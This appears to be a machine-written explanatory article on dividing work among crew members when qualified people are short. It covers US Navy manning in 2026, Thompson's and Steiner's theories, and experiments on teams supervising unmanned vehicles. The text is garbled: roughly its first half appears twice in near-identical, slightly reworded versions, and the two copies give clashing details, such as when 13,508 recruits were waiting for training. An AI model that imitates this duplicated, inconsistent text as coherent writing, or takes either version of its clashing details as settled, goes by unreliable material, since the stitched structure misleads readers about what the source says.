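# Role definition and crew design when people are short, from military crews to human oversight of AI

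## Crews, roles and the ways a shortage is absorbed

A crew is a small team with defined roles that operates equipment or a process together, often with changing members. Examples include the four soldiers in a tank, the watch on a ship's bridge, the two pilots of an airliner and the operators in a power station's control room. A crew's roles are set before people are assigned to them, whereas in most office teams the division of work develops around the people. An airline can roster two pilots who have never met and expect them to fly together an hour later, because both know what each role requires. Research on crews therefore deals with how to divide the work between roles, how many roles to have, whom to put in them and how to train them to work together. All of this is harder when qualified people are scarce, as they often are in armed forces and emergency services. Organisations that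 assign people to supervise AI systems now face versions of the same problem.

A post is a position that somebody must fill for the crew to operate. A role is the set of duties, information and authority attached to that post. A tank gunner has duties (finding and hitting targets), information (the view through the gunsight) and limited authority (normally the gunner fires only when the commander orders it). The distinction matters when somebody is missing, because a commander who has no replacement for the post can often still change the role by giving some of its duties to someone else. It is easy to move a duty without the information and authority it requires. An operator who takes over an alarm panel but can't see it from the chair, or isn't permitted to shut down the pump it monitors, lacks the information or authority to do the job.

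Taskwork is doing the duties of one's own role, and teamwork is coordinating them with everyone else's. A loader does taskwork when putting a round into the breech, and teamwork when telling the gunner that the gun is ready or noticing that the gunner has misheard the order. A person can be good at one and poor at the other, and most professional qualifications measure taskwork more than teamwork. Airlines developed crew resource management, a training in communication and mutual checking, to improve teamwork. Researchers use the term "shared mental model" for the overlapping knowledge that lets crew members anticipate each other.

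### How crew members depend on one another

How much teamwork a crew needs depends on how its members' work connects. In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James Thompson described three forms of dependence between the units of large organisations, which also apply fairly well to the crew of a turret or a cockpit.

- Pooled: people work separately and their results add up, as when two lookouts search opposite sides of the ship.
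- Sequential: one person's output is the next person's input, as when the loader must load before the gunner can fire.
- Reciprocal: outputs go back and forth, as when one pilot flies the approach, the other calls out deviations, and each responds to what the other has just done.

Thompson also described types of coordination, which Kamps (1999) lists alongside the forms of dependence. Pooled work needs only standard rules, and sequential work needs a plan or schedule. Reciprocal work needs people to adjust to each other as they go, which takes the most time and attention. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) includes the proposition that organisations turn to task forces or project groups when reciprocal work cuts across their departments. A crew looks like a permanent version of that arrangement, with the people who must adjust to each other placed within earshot.

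Losing one person has a different effect under each form. If one of two lookouts is missing, the ship loses roughly half of its search, but the other lookout works as well as before. If the loader is missing, the gun stops until someone else loads. If the monitoring pilot is missing, the aircraft still flies, but the remaining pilot has no one to catch mistakes and may not notice the loss of that check until a mistake happens.

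Fitting people's work together has a cost even when everyone is present. The psychologist Ivan Steiner called it process loss in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), and wrote the relation as

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

where potential productivity is the best the group could do given its members' resources and the demands of the task. When a firefighter stands ready at the nozzle and the pump operator has not heard the call for water, the seconds that go by are process loss. Some of the loss comes from poor coordination and some from slackening effort, because people may try less hard when their own contribution disappears into the group's. Later researchers objected that the formula allows only for subtraction, when groups sometimes gain from working together, for instance because one member's remark sets off an idea in another. For a crew running a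 known procedure against the clock, Steiner's pessimism seems the safer starting point.

A shortage affects both terms on the right-hand side. For example, four equally capable people who all have to coordinate with each other form 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs. If one person leaves, the crew loses a quarter of its members but half of its pairs. If coordination was taking up much of the crew's time, output may fall by less than a quarter, but if the others' work depended on a step the missing person did, it will fall by much more. Bringing in a stranger restores the potential productivity and the six pairs, but three of those pairs have never worked together.

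### What counts as a shortage

A crew has a manpower shortage when it has more posts to fill at a given hour than qualified people available. The whole organisation's headcount is a poor guide to this, because the number of available people falls at several stages between setting the budget and staffing the watch.

Readers can follow those stages in *Navy Readiness* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress. The Navy uses workload studies to set the number of sailors a ship requires, then funds positions and assigns people to them. On any given morning, some of the assigned people muster, or report for duty. Across aircraft carriers, surface ships and attack submarines, the Navy required 84,379 enlisted sailors and in November 2023 had 70,705 on board, about 16% fewer. On one carrier, on a weekday in port that October, about 83%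 of the assigned sailors mustered. The others may have been absent for reasons such as leave or a loan to another command. The two figures describe different groups of ships, but as an illustration, a crew with both shortfalls would have about 70 people on the job for every 100 required. A ship at sea should have more, because fewer of its people are away. The personnel officials who monitored assignments did not know how many sailors mustered. They thought Fleet Forces Command might have the figures, but it did not collect them.

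The Navy distinguishes "fill", the number of people aboard, from "fit", which accounts for their skill and experience. In a separate audit, GAO found that the Navy's calculation rules counted some junior sailors as filling positions that require senior ones, so even fit understated the shortage. On 19 of the 25 ships GAO visited for its maintenance study, fit was worse in the engineering department than on the ship as a whole. GAO cautioned that those ships do not represent the fleet.

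A large crew can also have few people qualified for a particular job. The carrier USS Abraham Lincoln carries about 5,000 people, but almost none of them could have stood in for Parker Moore when he was one of its nuclear reactor operators. He told Military Times that sailors hesitated to seek mental health care that could take them off the job because "there's only 30 people who can do it".

### The US Navy in 2026

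*Navy exceeds recruiting goal with over 45,000 new sailors* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Navy recruited 45,112 sailors in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, against a goal of 45,000. It was the third year in a row that the Navy met its goal, after falling 7,450 short in 2023. Retention also exceeded its targets, which Military Times put at 108.9% of the goal for enlisted sailors with up to six years of service, 117.9% for six to ten years, and 111.3% for ten to fourteen.

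Kilby (2026), the vice chief of naval operations, told Congress in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request for Military Readiness* that the Navy began fiscal 2025 about 23,000 sailors short at sea and was still 18,000 short in February 2026. In May the chief of naval operations, Caudle (2026), gave a fill rate of 88.2% in *On the Posture of the United States Navy*, which leaves roughly one post in eight empty. The shortage was shrinking, though perhaps not as fast as the Navy hoped. Kilby expected it to fall to 13,000 by the end of September. That meant cutting it by 5,000 in about seven months, or some 700 a month, but the pace he reported was "more than 300" a month.

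Recruiting and retention goals measure how many people join and how many stay over a year. The gap at sea is the number of posts empty at a given time, and a new recruit takes a long time to reach one. In *Military Department Personnel Chiefs*, Czerewko (2026), the Navy's personnel chief, acknowledged that recruiting had created more demand for training than the Navy could meet. By Ceder's account, another 13,508 recruits were waiting to start training at the end of the fiscal year. Recruits also start in the lowest ranks, and Military Times reported in February that the Navy was still struggling with gaps in key posts, especially the most senior enlisted ones. The Navy had made progress there. According to Czerewko, people of the right grade held over 94% of master chief posts, up from a historic low of around 40%. But master chief is only the top enlisted grade, and recruiting cannot produce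 experienced supervisors within a year.

Meanwhile, ships stayed at sea longer. The carrier USS Gerald R. Ford came home in May after 326 days, the longest deployment since the Vietnam War, and the Lincoln followed on 8 October after 321, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Abraham Lincoln Pulls into San Diego, Closing 321-Day Deployment* (2026). This was partly due to a shortage of ships to relieve them, as well as a shortage of sailors. Steven Wills, a retired surface warfare officer, told Military Times that the Navy did not have enough carriers for what it wanted to do. Caudle told sailors to prepare for longer deployments until both the force and the fleet had grown, according to Task & Purpose (2026).

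The strain this put on crews is harder to measure. Manning levels can affect watch rotations, sleep and the time left for ordinary duties, according to Military Times, and a sailor on the Lincoln described months of operations and drills "non-stop round the clock". In the Navy's 2025 survey, 40% of participants said their workload was too much and 53% said it was about right, while the share reporting high burnout had fallen from 27% in 2023 to 21%. But that survey came before the war with Iran, and the Navy was still analysing the 2026 one. The Navy had 16 major aviation mishaps and 11 major ship mishaps in fiscal 2026, both the highest in a decade, according to WVTF's *Navy hits 10-year high for accidents on ships and in the air* (2026). We can't tell from these figures what the empty posts contributed, because the Naval Safety Command listed no root cause and the pace of operations had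 also risen.

### Six ways to cover for a missing person

A commander who has a post and no qualified person for it can leave the post empty, merge it with another role, fill it with someone less experienced, borrow from another crew, lengthen everybody's hours, or hand the work to a machine. Commanders combine these options. One submarine that GAO visited had 18 posts in its auxiliary division, which looks after power generation, ventilation and other equipment, but only 12 people to fill them, including three on loan from other ships. The boat's experienced sailors had to train the junior ones on top of their own work.

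Leaving the post empty puts its work at risk, and how soon anyone notices depends on how the rest of the crew relies on that work. They notice immediately if the next person in a chain needs it, but a missing inspection or second check may go unnoticed for months. That delay makes such checks tempting to drop and makes it hard to trace a later failure back to the decision to leave the post empty.

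When two roles are merged, every duty is still assigned to someone, but both sets of duties may peak at the same time. An emergency that keeps the radio operator busy is likely to keep the navigator busy too. Merging can also remove a check unintentionally, if the person who sets a valve now also verifies the setting. Some roles look compatible until one of them takes priority. For example, sailors on an amphibious ship told GAO that rescue swimmers could be aboard but unavailable for maintenance, because their specialised duties could come first.

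When a less experienced person fills a post, the roster looks complete. That person may do the duties slowly, or wrongly in an unusual case, and a more experienced colleague has to watch and teach them, so part of the shortage moves to the colleague's post. I think the full-looking roster is also a risk, because headquarters has less reason to send help to a crew that appears full.

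## Crews, roles and the ways a shortage is absorbed

A crew is a small team with defined roles that operates equipment or a process together, and its members often change. Examples are the four soldiers in a tank, the watch on a ship's bridge, the two pilots of an airliner and the operators in a power station's control room. A crew's roles are defined before people are assigned to them, whereas in most office teams the division of work develops around the people. An airline can roster two pilots who have never met and expect them to fly together an hour later, because both know what each role requires. Research on crews therefore deals with how to divide the work between roles, how many roles to have, whom to assign to them and how to train those people to work together. All of this is harder when qualified people are scarce, as they often are in armed forces and emergency services. Organisations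 that assign people to supervise AI systems now face versions of the same problem.

A post is a position that somebody must fill for the crew to operate, whoever that is. The role is the duties, information and authority that come with the post. A tank gunner's duties are to find and hit targets, using the view through the gunsight, but the gunner's authority is limited and normally allows firing only when the commander orders it. When somebody is missing, the commander can't produce another person to fill the post but can often change the role by giving some of its duties to someone else. It is easy to reassign a duty without the information and authority it requires. An operator who is given an alarm panel can't fully take over that role if they can't see the panel from their chair or don't have permission to shut down the pump it monitors.

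Taskwork is doing the duties of one's own role, and teamwork is coordinating them with everyone else's. A loader does taskwork when putting a round into the breech, and teamwork when telling the gunner that the gun is ready or noticing that the gunner has misheard the order. A person can be good at one and poor at the other. Airlines developed crew resource management, which trains crews in communication and mutual checking, to address teamwork. Researchers call the overlapping knowledge that lets crew members anticipate each other a "shared mental model".

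### How crew members depend on one another

How much teamwork a crew needs depends on how its members' work connects. In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James Thompson described three forms of dependence between the units of large organisations. These forms also apply fairly well to crews in a turret or a cockpit.

- Pooled: people work separately and their results add up, as when two lookouts search opposite sides of the ship.
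- Sequential: one person's output is the next person's input, as when the loader must load before the gunner can fire.
- Reciprocal: outputs go back and forth, as when one pilot flies the approach, the other calls out deviations, and each responds to what the other has just done.

Thompson also described types of coordination, which Kamps (1999) lists alongside the forms of dependence. Standard rules are enough for pooled work. Sequential work needs a plan or schedule, and reciprocal work needs people to adjust to each other as they go, which takes the most time and attention. Thompson proposed that organisations turn to task forces or project groups when reciprocal work crosses departments (Nickols, 2019, *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*). A crew looks like a permanent version of such a group, with the people who must adjust to each other kept within earshot.

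The effect of losing one person depends on the form. If one of two lookouts is missing, the ship loses roughly half of its search, but the other lookout can still search as well as before. If the loader is missing, the gun stops until someone else loads. If the monitoring pilot is missing, the aircraft still flies, but nobody is there to catch the remaining pilot's mistakes, and that pilot may not notice the loss until a mistake occurs.

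Fitting people's work together has a cost even when everyone is present. The psychologist Ivan Steiner called it process loss in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), and wrote the relation as

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

where potential productivity is the best the group could do given its members' resources and the demands of the task. When a firefighter stands ready at the nozzle and the pump operator has not heard the call for water, the seconds that go by are process loss. Some of the loss comes from poor coordination and some from slackening effort, because people may try less hard when their own contribution disappears into the group's. Later researchers objected that the formula allows only for subtraction, when groups sometimes gain from working together, for instance because one member's remark sets off an idea in another. For a crew running a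 known procedure against the clock, Steiner's pessimism seems the safer starting point.

A shortage affects both terms on the right-hand side. Suppose four equally capable people all have to coordinate with each other, which makes 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs. Removing one person takes away a quarter of the crew but half of the pairs, since three people form only three. The crew may lose less than a quarter of its output if coordination was taking up much of its time, but it will lose much more if the missing person did one step in a sequence that the others depend on. Bringing in a stranger restores the potential productivity and the six pairs, but three of those pairs have never worked together.

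### What counts as a shortage

For a crew, a manpower shortage is a gap between the posts it must fill and the qualified people available at a given time. The organisation's total headcount is a poor guide to this gap, because the number of people available falls at several stages between setting the budget and staffing a watch.

*Navy Readiness* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, describes those stages. The Navy uses workload studies to determine how many sailors a ship requires, then funds positions and assigns people to them. On any given morning, some of the assigned people muster, meaning that they report for duty. Across aircraft carriers, surface ships and attack submarines, the Navy required 84,379 enlisted sailors and in November 2023 had 70,705 on board, about 16% fewer. On one carrier, on a weekday in port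 that October, about 83% of the assigned sailors mustered. The others may have been on leave or on loan to another command, among other reasons. The two figures describe different groups of ships, but as an illustration, a crew with both losses would have about 70 people on the job for every 100 required. A ship at sea should do better, because fewer of its people are away. The personnel officials who monitored assignments did not know how many sailors mustered. Some officials thought Fleet Forces Command might have the figures, but it did not collect them.

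The Navy distinguishes "fill", the number of people aboard, from "fit", which takes account of their skill and experience. In a separate audit, GAO found that the Navy's calculation rules counted some junior sailors as filling positions that require senior ones, so even fit understated the gap. On 19 of the 25 ships GAO visited for its maintenance study, fit was worse in the engineering department than on the ship as a whole. GAO cautioned that those ships are not representative of the fleet.

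Qualification requirements can also leave a large crew with few people who can fill a particular post. The carrier USS Abraham Lincoln carries about 5,000 sailors. Parker Moore, a nuclear reactor operator who once served on the ship, told Military Times that sailors hesitated to seek mental health care that could take them off the job because "there's only 30 people who can do it".

### The US Navy in 2026

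The Navy recruited 45,112 new sailors in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, against a goal of 45,000 (Ceder, 2026, *Navy exceeds recruiting goal with over 45,000 new sailors*). It met its goal for the third year in a row, after falling 7,450 short in 2023. Military Times reported that retention was also above target, at 108.9% of the goal for enlisted sailors with up to six years of service, 117.9% for those with six to ten, and 111.3% for those with ten to fourteen.

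Even so, the Navy began fiscal 2025 about 23,000 sailors short at sea and was still 18,000 short in February 2026, according to its vice chief, Kilby (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request for Military Readiness*. In May the chief of naval operations, Caudle (2026), gave a fill rate of 88.2% in *On the Posture of the United States Navy*, which leaves roughly one post in eight empty. The shortage was shrinking, but the Navy's target looks ambitious. Kilby expected the shortage to fall to 13,000 by the end of September. That meant filling 5,000 posts in about seven months, or some 700 a month, when the pace he reported was "more than 300" a month.

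Recruiting and retention goals measure how many people join and how many stay over a year. The gap at sea is the number of posts empty at a given time, and a new recruit takes a long time to reach one. The Navy's personnel chief, Czerewko (2026), acknowledged in *Military Department Personnel Chiefs* that recruiting had created more demand for training than the Navy could meet. According to Ceder, another 13,508 recruits were waiting to start training in fiscal 2027. Recruits who reach a ship also start in junior posts, while Military Times reported in February that the Navy was still struggling with gaps in key posts, especially the most senior enlisted ones. The Navy had made progress there. By Czerewko's figures, people of the right grade held over 94% of master chief posts, compared with historic lows of around 40%. But master chief is only the top enlisted grade, and recruiting cannot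 produce experienced supervisors within a year.

Meanwhile the ships stayed out longer. The carrier USS Gerald R. Ford came home in May after 326 days, the longest deployment since the Vietnam War, and the Lincoln followed on 8 October after 321, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Abraham Lincoln Pulls into San Diego, Closing 321-Day Deployment* (2026). A shortage of relief ships contributed, as well as the shortage of sailors. Steven Wills, a retired surface warfare officer, told Military Times that the Navy did not have enough carriers for what it wanted to do. Caudle said sailors should prepare for longer deployments until both the force and the fleet had grown, according to Task & Purpose (2026).

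The strain this put on crews is harder to measure. Military Times noted that manning levels can affect watch rotations, sleep and the time left for ordinary duties, and a sailor on the Lincoln described months of operations and drills "non-stop round the clock". In the Navy's 2025 survey, 40% of participants said their workload was too much and about 53% said it was about right. The share reporting high burnout had fallen from 27% in 2023 to 21%. However, that survey came before the war with Iran, and the Navy was still analysing the 2026 one. The Navy had 16 major aviation mishaps and 11 major ship mishaps in fiscal 2026, both the highest in a decade, according to WVTF's *Navy hits 10-year high for accidents on ships and in the air* (2026). But the Naval Safety Command listed no root cause, and the pace of operations had also risen, so these totals don't show what effect the empty posts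 had.

### Six ways to cover for a missing person

A commander who has no qualified person for a post can leave it empty, merge it with another role, fill it with someone less experienced, borrow from another crew, lengthen everybody's hours, or give the work to a machine. In practice commanders combine these options. One submarine that GAO visited had 18 posts in its auxiliary division, which looks after power generation, ventilation and other equipment. Only 12 people were present, including three on loan from other ships, and the experienced sailors had to train the junior ones on top of their own work.

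Leaving a post empty puts its work at risk, and how soon anyone notices depends on how other work relies on it. A gap in a chain of tasks shows immediately. A missed inspection or second check may not show for months, which makes those duties tempting to drop and a later failure hard to trace back to the decision to drop them.

Merging two roles keeps every duty assigned to someone, but both sets of duties may peak at the same time. An emergency that keeps the radio operator busy is likely to keep the navigator busy too. Merging can also remove a check unintentionally, if the person who sets a valve now also verifies the setting. Roles that seem compatible can still conflict when one takes priority. Sailors on an amphibious ship told GAO that rescue swimmers could be aboard but unavailable for maintenance, because their specialised duties could come first.

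Filling a post with a less experienced person makes the roster look complete. The newcomer may be slow or make mistakes in unusual cases, and a more experienced colleague has to watch and teach them, so part of the shortage moves to that colleague's post. The apparently full roster is also a risk, because it gives headquarters less reason to send help.

A borrowed person may know the taskwork well but won't know this crew's habits or this ship's faults, so teamwork suffers, at least at first. The loan also leaves a gap in the lending crew, and whether it is worthwhile depends on which crew needs the person more. Sometimes there is nobody to borrow, as on a submarine on patrol.

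Longer hours keep the work with people who are qualified and know each other, which is probably why commanders choose them so readily. If three people cover one post around the clock, each works eight hours. If one leaves, the other two must work twelve. Every shift is still covered, but each of them loses four hours a day that used to go to sleep, training or repairs. This may make them less alert now and less willing to stay in the job later. A personnel admiral told Military Times that the Navy's analysis of its exit surveys found the pace of operations was the main reason sailors gave for leaving. Each experienced sailor who leaves adds to the shortage.

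A machine can take over duties, but a role also includes information and authority, and somebody has to decide how much of each the machine gets. Somebody also has to set the machine up, watch it and step in when it fails, and this work may not appear on the list of posts. The crew can lose teamwork that nobody wrote down, such as the loader's habit of mentioning that the gunner sounds tired. It can also lose skill. If the machine fails, the crew is a person short again, possibly at its busiest moment, and whoever steps in may not have done the job by hand for months.

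## Dividing the work among operators

An empty post hurts some crews more than others, partly because of how they had divided the work. In a functional division, each operator does one kind of task for the whole crew, as when one firefighter runs the pump and two others handle the hoses. In a self-contained division, which researchers usually call "divisional", each operator does every kind of task for one part of the work. In air traffic control, for example, each controller handles the aircraft in one sector.

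Functional division lets people specialise and makes it clear who should do what. It also makes the work sequential, in Thompson's terms, so operators may have to wait for each other. If many tasks of one kind arrive together, they queue for one operator while the others have time to spare. Self-contained division creates pooled dependence, so operators rarely wait for each other and any of them can take the next task. But two operators may take the same task, or each may assume the other has it.

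Self-contained division also requires more training. If there are two kinds of task, a functional crew of three needs three qualifications, one per person, and a self-contained crew of three needs six, two per person. An organisation short of qualified people may not be able to form self-contained crews.

### Nine vehicles and three operators

In *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, Cummings and Mekdeci (2009) asked whether a team's output equals the sum of its members' individual efforts. In their experiment, ten teams of three each carried out simulated search-and-rescue missions with nine unmanned vehicles, three per operator. Gao, Cummings and Solovey later reanalyzed the data in *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams* to find out where the teams had lost time.

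Unidentified contacts appeared on a map, and an operator had to send a scout vehicle to identify each one as friendly or a threat. Rescue vehicles then dropped aid to friendly contacts, and tactical vehicles neutralised threats. In functional teams, each of the three operators controlled all three vehicles of one type, while in self-contained teams, each controlled one vehicle of each type. Operators could type messages to each other but had to press a button to see their teammates' vehicles.

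Each mission had 16 contacts. A new one appeared every 30 seconds under steady arrivals, while erratic arrivals came in two bursts, centred on 75 and 225 seconds into the mission. Every team worked under all four combinations of work division and arrival pattern. The researchers measured the average time from a contact's appearance until the team had aided or neutralised it.

Functional teams did better overall and when contacts arrived steadily, but self-contained teams did better when contacts arrived erratically. This is likely because one operator in a functional team has to identify every contact in a burst, while all three operators in a self-contained team can start identifying contacts at once.

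The statistics for this result contain an error. Gao and colleagues report F(1, 24) = 1.484 with p < 0.01 for the overall advantage of functional teams, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the division of work had no effect. But an F of 1.484 with those degrees of freedom gives a p of about 0.24, which is not significant. One guess is that the decimal point was misplaced, since an F of 14.84 would give a p below 0.001. The abstract of the 2009 paper gives no test statistics, and Gao and Cummings (2014), in *Barriers to Robust and Effective Human-Agent Teamwork*, call the overall difference significant without giving an F value.

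The interaction, the finding that the better division depended on the arrivals, has a smaller problem. The paper gives a p of 0.04, but its printed F of 10.47 corresponds to a p of about 0.004. The interaction is significant either way, so it is safer to rely on it than on the claim that functional teams did better overall.

### Why the self-contained teams lost time

One reason was duplicated work. Self-contained teams averaged 16.65 assignment conflicts per mission, in which two vehicles went to the same contact, or about one conflict per contact. Functional teams averaged 9.75, though the number varied so much between missions that a few bad ones may account for much of the average. Self-contained teams also averaged 3.40 engagement conflicts, in which two operators tried to work on the same contact at once. Functional teams had none, as one would expect when only one operator has the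 right vehicle for each task.

Gao and colleagues describe a moment when five of one team's nine vehicles were idle while a contact waited with no vehicle assigned to it. The operator called Charlie had sent vehicles to four other contacts, then found that teammates had already claimed all of them.

Teams could sort out such clashes by typing messages, but this took time. In one exchange, Alpha and Bravo both claimed a contact. Charlie, though not appointed as leader, told Alpha to leave it to Bravo, who was closer.

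In teams that sent more messages, contacts waited less time for a vehicle (r = −0.427), and shorter waits went with faster completion (r = 0.392). Gao and colleagues conclude that communication improved performance indirectly. This is plausible, but the number of messages did not correlate significantly with completion time, and better-organised teams may simply have sent more messages.

Gao and Cummings propose a model of how these failures arise. Each operator has beliefs about where everyone's vehicles are and which of them are free. Let k_ij be the distance from a contact to operator j's nearest free vehicle of the right type, as operator i believes it to be. If i believes that j has no such vehicle free, k_ij is infinite. Operator i takes the contact if

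k_ii < k_ij for every other operator j

Each operator sends a vehicle to a contact if they think theirs is the closest one available. Suppose Alpha's vehicle is 4 km from a contact and Bravo's is 6 km away. If both operators know this, only Alpha sends a vehicle. If Bravo wrongly thinks Alpha is busy, both do. If Alpha wrongly thinks Bravo's vehicle is only 3 km away, neither does. Out-of-date beliefs can therefore lead operators to duplicate work or neglect contacts.

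Operators can correct their teammates' beliefs about them by announcing what they are doing, if the teammates read the message, and can correct their own beliefs about their teammates by asking. Functional teams need much less of this communication because the type of vehicle usually determines who should go.

### Showing which contacts are taken

In a second experiment, Gao, Cummings and Solovey tested whether a better display could reduce the need to talk. They analysed 24 teams of three students, all using a self-contained division of the work. Half of the teams had steady arrivals and half had erratic arrivals, and each team tried four versions of the display. One version added no information. One turned a contact's icon white and shrank it once somebody had assigned a vehicle to it, one listed the contacts nobody had claimed, and one combined the icons and the list.

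| Display | Average completion time (seconds) | Chat messages | Workload rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional information | 292 | 13.8 | 49.8 |
| Changed icons | 277 | 5.8 | 47.8 |
| List of unclaimed contacts | 262 | 5.2 | 47.5 |
| Icons and list | 242 | 5.0 | 45.9 |

With both aids, teams finished contacts about 17% faster and sent fewer than half as many messages. The biggest drop was in messages reporting what the sender was doing or about to do, which the display now showed. Operators needed this information, and typing was a slow way to share it, which helps to explain why less communication went with longer waits in the first experiment but faster work in the second.

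The changed icons reduced conflicts more than the list did, but teams were faster with the list, so duplicated work was only part of the problem. Participants said the list helped them notice new contacts and check whether they had forgotten any. Identifying a contact and responding to it took only about 40 to 70 seconds of work on average. Contacts spent most of their time waiting or with a vehicle on its way, so a crew can lose a lot of time even if nobody works slowly.

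The second experiment shows that a better display can make a self-contained crew faster. It had no functional teams, so it doesn't show whether that crew would then beat a functional one under steady arrivals. Its completion times also aren't comparable with those from the first experiment, because the screens had a lower resolution, which left part of the map out of view, and the participants took longer over the same tasks.

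### What happens when one person is missing

A shortage can change which division is better, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose searching for a contact takes one minute, responding to it takes three, and more contacts are always waiting. A functional crew has one searcher and two responders. The searcher can find one contact a minute, but the responders can finish only 0.67 a minute between them, so the searcher is idle a third of the time. In a self-contained crew, each person spends four minutes on a contact from start to finish, so three people finish 0.75 a minute.

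If one person is missing, the functional crew has one searcher and one responder and finishes 0.33 contacts a minute, while the self-contained crew finishes 0.50.

| Division | Contacts per minute, three people | Contacts per minute, two people |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Self-contained, no duplicated effort | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Self-contained, 20% of effort duplicated | 0.60 | 0.40 |

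With three people, the self-contained crew is slower than the functional one if it duplicates more than about 11% of its effort, but with two people it can duplicate up to a third before it becomes slower. At 20% duplication, the self-contained crew is therefore slower with all three people but faster when one is missing. The two-person crew should also have fewer clashes, because it has only one pair of people to coordinate instead of three.

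The functional crew's 0.33 also holds only if one of the remaining operators can search. If the missing person is the only qualified searcher, the crew finishes nothing more after dealing with the contacts already found.

The comparison would change if specialists worked faster. If practice cut the responders' time from three minutes to 2 minutes 40 seconds, the functional crew at full strength would also reach 0.75. It could reach the same rate at current speeds if the searcher helped respond when idle, which would require one extra qualification rather than three.

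### Fixed sectors or a shared pool

A crew with a self-contained division still has to decide whether to give each operator a fixed share of the work or let everyone draw from a common pool. Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli (2012), in *Teamwork in controlling multiple robots*, compared the two arrangements in 24 pairs of people who used simulated robots to search for disaster victims. Some pairs split the 24 robots evenly, with 12 for each person, and others shared control of all 24.

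The case for a pool comes from queueing theory. With fixed sectors, one operator can have a queue of robots needing help while the other has none. A pool avoids this because whoever is free takes the next request. Suppose that requests arrive at random, take four minutes on average with the usual random variation, and keep each of two operators busy 80% of the time. The standard formulas give an average wait of 16 minutes with two separate queues and about 7 minutes with a shared one.

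However, this calculation leaves out the time people spend coordinating. Gao, Cummings and Solovey note in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* that fixed sectors give each operator fewer robots to monitor, which matters because one person can supervise only a limited number. They also list differences in ability and effort among the factors that could affect the choice. A pool might, for example, make it harder to notice that one operator is leaving most of the work to the other.

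In the experiment, pairs with a pool reported a lower workload than pairs with sectors, and communicated more. They were also better placed to help each other with their roles, for example by taking over a task or correcting a mistake. Gao and colleagues call this backup behaviour, and their computer model of the pairs matched the experiment much better once they included it. But backup behaviour can do harm if the helper neglects their own work, especially when the workload was already evenly spread.

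Earlier military research also found that the better structure depends on the situation. MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty (2004) studied command-and-control teams, including six-person teams running a simulated joint task force. According to Gao and colleagues, functional teams did better when the tasks and environment were predictable, and self-contained teams did better when these were uncertain. Teams that needed less coordination and communicated less also performed better.

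Given that last finding, it makes more sense to reduce the crew's need to talk, through the division of work or a shared display, than to tell them to talk less. Hocevar's *Autonomous vs. Interdependent Structures* describes another simulated task force, for which researchers used a computer model to design fairly autonomous units that would need little coordination.

### Crews flying several aircraft

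Most safety regulators allow a crew to fly only one remotely piloted aircraft at a time because of concerns about workload, according to Marshall, Sanderson and Neal (2023) in *A Multi-Method Approach To Work Design for Crew*. More automation may allow crews to fly several at once, but Marshall and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how such a crew should divide its work.

Two people operating two aircraft could each take one and do everything for it, or one could fly both while the other handles both sets of sensors and the radio. When each has an aircraft and one develops a fault, its operator can concentrate on the fault without neglecting the other aircraft. If one person flies both, that person has to deal with the fault while keeping the second aircraft safe, though the other operator is free to talk to air traffic control.

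The University of Queensland project *Designing work roles for crew operating multiple unmanned aircraft* (2021 to 2025) aimed to produce recommendations on these roles. Neal and Sanderson, who worked on the project, and Marshall describe the research methods in the 2023 paper. They start with cognitive work analysis, which maps the purposes and constraints of the work, then build computational models of different designs and test designs with human operators. Each step is meant to address limitations of the one before.

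*Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) describes a desktop simulation of how work becomes more complex when several operators have to coordinate several aircraft. More aircraft add work directly, but adding an operator also adds coordination, so a larger crew may gain less capacity than its size suggests.

### Sharing a task or offloading it

Crews also have to decide how to divide the work from moment to moment. Two operators can share a task, with both remaining responsible for it, or one can offload it to the other, who takes it over completely. *Always in (partner) action?* (Stasch, Mack and Hilla, 2025) describes an experiment that offers some indirect evidence on when each approach might help.

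The analysis covered 38 people, nearly all of them German officer cadets, who used a simple flight simulator. They had to steer with a joystick while monitoring gauges, answering radio messages and managing fuel. Sometimes they were told to put steering first, and sometimes to give every task equal attention. They worked alone and then in pairs. In a pair, both people steered together throughout. One also did all the other tasks by hand, and the other could help with those only by talking.

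People who worked alone and put steering first steered better but neglected the other tasks. They missed 4.25 more monitoring events per block than the average of 2.5 when all tasks got equal attention. A partner helped most with these neglected tasks. A partner also improved steering when the instructions were to treat all tasks equally. When steering came first, the partner did not improve it and may have made it slightly worse.

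Stasch and colleagues therefore recommend that a pilot who is concentrating on steering keep that task and hand others to the second person. When the pilot divides attention among all the tasks, they suggest that the second person share the steering as well. This seems sensible, but they did not test it. The second person in the experiment was never allowed to operate the other controls, and no pair offloaded a whole task to that person.

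The pairs had also practised alone first, so some of their improvement may have come from that practice. Most participants had no flight experience, and real pilots don't normally steer together. Still, the results suggest that a second person adds little to a task that already has someone's full attention. The second person may be more useful handling whatever the first is neglecting.

### What a written role must settle

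A written role, whether an entry in a ship's watch list or a prompt that gives an AI agent its job, must specify the holder's duties, information and authority, and who takes over if the holder can't continue. Some of these are obvious when the crew is complete and the work is routine, but become harder to decide when someone is missing or several things happen at once.

A role's duties must specify which tasks belong to it, as well as what kind they are. "Respond to contacts" is clear enough for a single responder, but three responders also need a rule for who takes which contact, such as an area of the map for each person. Operators also need to know when a task is finished, so that a searcher doesn't identify a contact and leave the responder waiting to hear about it.

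The role must also specify what its holder needs to see and has to tell others. In the robot experiment, operators with fixed sectors could see where their partner's robots were but not the video from them, so they could hardly have caught a victim that their partner had missed. If a role includes checking someone else's work, its holder needs access to that work. If a display can show automatically who has taken a task, the crew shouldn't have to rely on people remembering to report it.

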